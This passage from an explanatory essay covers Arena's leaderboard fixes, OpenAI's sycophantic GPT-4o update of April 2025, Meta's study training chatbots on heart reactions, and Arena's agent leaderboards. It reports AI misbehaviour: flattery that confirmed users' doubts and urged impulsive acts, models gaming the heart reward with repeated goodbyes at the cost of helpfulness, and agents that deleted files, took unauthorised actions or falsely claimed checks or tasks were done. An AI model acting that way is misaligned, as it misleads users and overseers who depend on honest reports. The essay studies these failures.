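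Arena did adopt a weaker remedy. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena calls the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. An earlier LMArena policy applied a similar label only when more than ten versions were being tested at once. Collecting new votes is a sensible way to correct for luck, because those votes were not used to choose the winning version. It does not correct for choosing a version that suits Arena's voters better than other users. Arena also now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

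Other changes dealt with the voters. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter for people whose votes look arbitrary, added in September 2025. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. In these, people favoured the answer on the left, and also answers from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. For the first bias, the formula becomes

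P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(left score − right score + b))

where b is the advantage of being on the left. If the left answer wins 52 per cent of comparisons between equally good models, b is 0.08. Statisticians had long used a similar term for whichever food sample a taster tried first.

In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes, which addresses the errors that the graduate students had caught and the voters had missed. In October it reported training image generators on 5 million of its votes and on explicit written criteria. One generator reached second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. The criteria meant that the generators were trained for more than popularity, but the high ranking is weak evidence of general quality because the training data came from the same site.

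The leaderboard's operators also have more at stake than they did in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This gives Arena a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks, although it also has a reason to protect its reputation for fairness.

### The GPT-4o update

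On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

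The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Such a signal can change what a model learns, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the users' signal has a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.66. If it has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI did not give its real weights, but it believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

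The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the live experiment seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released it because of the users' response, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

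OpenAI had all the main safeguards from search in some form. Its guidelines, in the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test before the launch measured it. It had expert raters but overruled them in favor of users' reactions. Google had done the opposite, giving raters priority over clicks partly because of clickbait. OpenAI also had several measures, but they were not independent, since a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a live experiment that counts them. This is another case of teaching to the test.

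OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which appeared on 2 May and gave most of the details above. In the second, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if live experiments looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It was also adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial in which users could give direct feedback.

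Neither explanation included a promise to stop training on users' ratings. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction resembles Bing's decision to count return visits instead of searches. This approach may work less well for a chatbot, because people might keep coming back to one that flatters them. The promise to let testers' doubts block a launch deals more directly with what went wrong.

### Training on heart reactions

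Meta tried a similar reward signal and published measurements of its effects. Its chatbot, Meta AI, lets people attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to use these hearts because paid raters who follow guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though most users who liked a reply probably never thought of adding a heart. TAMER, by contrast, had not learned from the absence of feedback.

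The reward model was nevertheless good at comparing versions. Han and colleagues had it score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had measured in live experiments. Before showing a new version to anyone, Meta could therefore estimate whether it would get more hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both trained on comparisons by expert raters, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live experiment:

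| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28 per cent gain is convincing. The moderate version's 9.7 per cent gain is less certain, because its margin of error runs from just under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. Even that margin is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned each user to one version but calculated the error as if every prompt were independent. A few people who often give hearts could affect the results for many prompts.

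The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye. People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for example when a user kept typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

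Han and colleagues avoided the growth in length that OpenAI had seen in its 2020 summaries. They checked beforehand that their reward model had little preference for longer or shorter replies, and the average length changed by no more than 2 per cent.

Meta kept more of the earlier safeguards than Arena had. It included raters' judgements in the reward and measured helpfulness and safety separately. These measurements showed that training for more hearts reduced helpfulness, and the researchers found the goodbyes by reading the replies. The safeguards did not prevent either problem because the training added the rewards together, so a policy could make up for lost helpfulness by earning more hearts. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness.

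Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, defined as still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after the first visit. When the share of replies with hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 52 per cent. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. The live experiment measured hearts, not retention, so it does not show whether the friendlier models kept more users. Han and colleagues listed retention as a possible future training signal but warned that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

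Han and colleagues wrote that their study was inspired by recommendation systems, which had long learned from clicks, views and likes. They cited work at YouTube and Facebook.

### Judging agents by what users do

A vote between two answers is less useful when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools such as a command line. The user may not notice a deleted file or a check that the agent reported but did not run. In June 2026 Arena therefore launched a leaderboard for agents that uses signs from real sessions, such as whether people download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again.

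Arena soon had to correct one of these measures, steerability, which originally recorded how often a model fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score 80 per cent, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score zero, even though the second model needed far less correction. In September Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts. Bing's count of searches had a similar fault.

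In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions for failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. That month Arena also began using a language model to decide which failed commands were the agent's fault, after simple rules had misclassified some of them. A language model can review far more sessions than a person can, but it may be biased. Arena had reported in September that language models acting as judges prefer their own answers 70 per cent more often than people do.
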